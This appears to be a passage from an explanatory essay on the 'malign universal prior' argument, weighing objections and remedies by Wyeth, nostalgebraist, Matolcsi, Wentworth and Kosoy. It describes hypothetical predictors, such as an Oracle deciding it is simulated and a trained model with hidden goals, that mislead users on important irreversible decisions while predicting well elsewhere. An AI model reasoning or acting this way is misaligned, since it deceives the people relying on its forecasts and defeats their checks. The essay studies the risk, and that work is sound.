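| Singling out our universe | – | 970 | 970 |
| Singling out the camera | – | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,270 | 1,330 |

The manipulators lead by 30 bits, or about a billion to 1, in the first case, and the honest model leads by the same margin in the second. The cases differ by only 60 bits, less than eight characters of text, and nobody can estimate any of these bit counts that precisely. A different reference machine could easily change the result.

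The table also omits an important alternative, a program that simulates our universe and contains a rule such as "find a system that uses forecasts to make important decisions, and read its data". This program would save as many bits on specifying the camera as the manipulators do, without needing any manipulators. With a rule of 100 bits, its total is 1,000 + 100 + 140 = 1,240, which is 30 bits less than theirs even in the first case. The argument therefore requires that letting intelligent beings evolve, and reading what they choose to write, takes fewer bits than describing an important decision directly. Whether it does seems to be the crux, and the answer is far from obvious.

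Equal log loss is also a demanding assumption. If the manipulators' picture of our world is slightly wrong and adds 0.001 bits per symbol to their log loss, they fall 1,000 bits behind over a million symbols. Xu acknowledges that the manipulators might need a very precise simulation of our history, which could take more computing power than the attempt is worth to them, since they could use that power for other things they value.

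### Why the honest model pays so much for its location

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument because he thought that taking simulations seriously doesn't make a good method of induction the victim of an attack. He reasoned that if the evidence suggests we live in a simulation, we should believe it too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he came to think that this reply fails.

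The prior in Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer is carrying out the induction. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust as from a robot's sensor. The honest model therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data reach a forecaster. People don't find this fact surprising, since anything that reasons about our universe must be part of it. A model containing manipulators can specify most of that information in few bits, because manipulators only want to influence decision-makers. Its advantage therefore comes from something the prior leaves out rather than from evidence that manipulators exist.

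Wyeth still doubts most of the premises. The manipulators' universe has to be simple and has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take too many bits to specify. The manipulators must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about other universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about them this way is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't calculate. Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, or the manipulators would need far more simulations to include it.

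Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the programs that predicted interference then. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the remaining threats become rarer, though this could take many years. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

### Can the beings foresee the forecaster?

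The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the fifth premise in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Beings inside a program can influence the Solomonoff mixture, but no program can compute it, so they can't work out what effect they would have or simulate anyone who computes it. They can only look for forecasters who use a computable substitute, which they can reason about. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the beings would have almost no influence on the substitute.

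Even a slow substitute creates a problem if it runs the beings' own program. Their simulation of the forecaster then contains a simulation of themselves, which contains the forecaster again, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the inner copy reaches the moment when the program reads its output, that moment is long past for the beings watching.

A commenter on the post replied that influencing a process rarely requires simulating all of it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the whole government. A chess program has to account for an opponent who also anticipates its moves, but it can play well even if it handles the deeper levels of this reasoning very crudely.

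nostalgebraist answered that approximations don't always behave like the ideal they approximate. In a loop where each level depends on a rougher version of itself, small errors could change the whole outcome. The participants also discussed reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device. These avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random. One participant expected any message sent through such a loop to dissolve into noise. Another pointed out that if only two of 2<sup>100</sup> possible actions are consistent, the loop still conveys 99 bits. Nobody produced a formal model that settled the matter.

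These doubts are strongest against the idea that the beings calculate exactly how the forecaster will respond. Copying the camera recordings requires only a good guess about which decisions matter and a simulation of our universe, which is possible in principle if our universe is computable. The point about speed is harder to answer, because it means the forecaster must be using a prior that hardly penalises slow programs.

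nostalgebraist also questions the motive. If the manipulators and their victims all live inside programs and reason in similar ways, beings who decide to manipulate others should expect others to manipulate them. They would all be better off if nobody did it. This objection denies the fourth premise, but it fails if some forecasters are naive enough to be safe targets and unlikely to retaliate.

### The same argument without short programs

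David Matolcsi thinks most of this debate is a distraction. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) uses an ordinary argument about simulations instead of one based on the universal prior.

In Matolcsi's story, people must either fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands, and they ask a superintelligent Oracle which choice their president will approve of in ten years' time. The Oracle expects humanity to win a war, but it also reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there might be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, run by someone who wants to influence real Oracles. The simulators can make the president it sees approve if it recommends the choice they like and disapprove if it doesn't. The Oracle estimates that the simulators'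 values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

The two versions correspond closely. Christiano's manipulators matter because their universe has a short program and they write their output in a place that is easy to specify, while Matolcsi's matter because they have the computing power to run many simulations. Matolcsi's manipulators can live in a universe like ours, and the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about them, so neither the uncomputability of the mixture nor the shortest route to intelligent life is an obstacle.

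However, running more simulations doesn't necessarily give the manipulators more weight. In a version of the argument by Wei Dai that Wyeth quotes, the manipulators' universe has the same laws as ours but different starting conditions, and they run a trillion simulations of our world. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that this doesn't give them a trillion times the weight of a single simulation. A program also has to specify which simulation it reads, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which can cancel the advantage. Matolcsi's argument therefore avoids some objections to the original but needs its own way of counting observers.

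Matolcsi's main criticism is that the people asked for the wrong quantity. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated decision. The Oracle is right to assign a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation. But the real decision accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake, so a forecaster who cared about the consequences would act almost as if the simulations didn't exist. On this view, the probabilities may be correct, but it is a mistake to base the decision on them without considering the stakes.

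This is a good reply for someone who can say what is at stake in each case. It doesn't help with a plain sequence predictor, which outputs only the probability of the next symbol. The user would have to look inside the programs to find which ones describe a world where the decision matters, which raises again the difficulty of finding a lamp inside a network.

### Why more data may not help

In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth objects that the argument seems to conflict with the theorems about Solomonoff induction. By the regret bound, the mixture's total log loss is at most 1,300 bits above that of the honest model in the table. If the manipulators lead by 30 bits and predict something that doesn't happen, the mixture loses about 30 bits, their program drops out, and the honest model takes over. So given enough data, misleading programs must lose their influence.

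Wentworth allows for exceptions when the forecasts affect the data or when the world contains another Solomonoff predictor. In these cases the honest model may be uncomputable, so the theorem would not cover it. Wentworth attributes the problem to these conditions and thinks a theory that handled them properly would remove it.

A participant in the same discussion, apparently Christiano, replied that manipulators can succeed if there are important decisions whose outcomes never reach the forecaster as data, and if they can recognise those decisions. They can then mislead on those decisions and predict perfectly everywhere else without penalty. If the government carries out the first plan, for example, the cameras never show what the second would have led to, so a false forecast about the second plan adds no bits to their loss. A single mistake can also be enough if it is irreversible, and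 the regret bound doesn't limit when mistakes happen.

The reply also accepts that the problem isn't important if the forecaster gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from mistakes. Wentworth adds that the feedback could instead come from training the forecaster in advance on similar questions whose answers we know. This works only if no program with significant weight can distinguish the practice questions from the real ones.

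Another precaution is to act only when all models with more than some small share of the weight agree. But if the threshold is a billionth, the honest model counts only if it is within about 30 bits of the leading model. Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, or basing it on precise details of history that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The manipulators then couldn't tell in advance which forecasters would give their universe a short program. This removes much of the advantage of picking targets, unless the manipulators can simulate the history with little computation or coordinate with manipulators in other universes.

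### Time limits and trained models

A penalty for running time counts against slow universes, but the *Kt* penalty is small. If the manipulators' program takes a million times as many steps as the honest model, it loses only 20 bits, and its 30-bit lead in the first case shrinks to ten. It would have to take about a billion times as many steps to lose the whole lead. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses the speed prior as a remedy but says it is unlikely to work by itself.

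A strict time limit has a larger effect. It excludes programs that simulate whole universes, including the honest model of ours, and leaves programs that use shortcuts to predict what the cameras record. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post argued that this makes induction safe, because the regret bound still holds against every program within the limits. Another answered that one of those shortcuts could be a reasoning system with goals. It could stay well within the bound and make its few errors where they would affect the decisions it wanted to influence. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, but it also gives no reason to expect it.

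Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that supports the same conclusion. A fast way to solve a classification problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Requiring the search to find the fastest possible network might make the whole program slower. The fastest program could therefore contain a network that does unnecessary computation, some of which might serve another goal.

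No neural network has the capacity to simulate a universe until life evolves, so the literal argument doesn't apply to trained models, but a more general version might. Training is a search for a good predictor, and as one reply to nostalgebraist points out, a search that isn't perfectly efficient may find a predictor that reasons better than the search does. If that predictor has goals, its accurate predictions don't show what they are. Christiano has used roughly the same reasoning to argue that the preferences built into neural networks could make them fail catastrophically in new situations. This version doesn't require other universes. It depends on which goals training produces, and we can't tell that from program lengths.

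Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's post, argues that something close to the original version could affect any sufficiently powerful AI system that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations, and can reason well about what kinds of civilisation exist and what they would simulate. Such a system wouldn't have to run the other universes, because it could reach the same conclusion by abstract reasoning, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. To prevent this, Kosoy proposes that hypotheses describe the world directly instead of the system's observations, so that the honest model no longer needs extra bits to locate the observer. The reply that appears to be Christiano's expresses doubt that this is enough.

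Critics find it unlikely that a realistic system would reason this way and then act on the result. One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post expects that a system developed from a language model could recognise and ignore the manipulation, much as people do. Matolcsi and Wyeth also doubt that the argument will matter in practice, and Christiano, in what appears to be his reply, considers it unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. None of these judgements is based on an experiment.

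The argument is a warning to anyone who uses posterior weight as a measure of trust, even if no manipulators exist. If a misleading program has nearly all the weight, the mixture repeats its forecast. A high weight is good evidence that a program's next forecast is reliable when that forecast resembles its past ones and an error would soon show up. For a single irreversible decision, two programs with the same record can deserve very different degrees of trust, but only their lengths determine which ranks higher.
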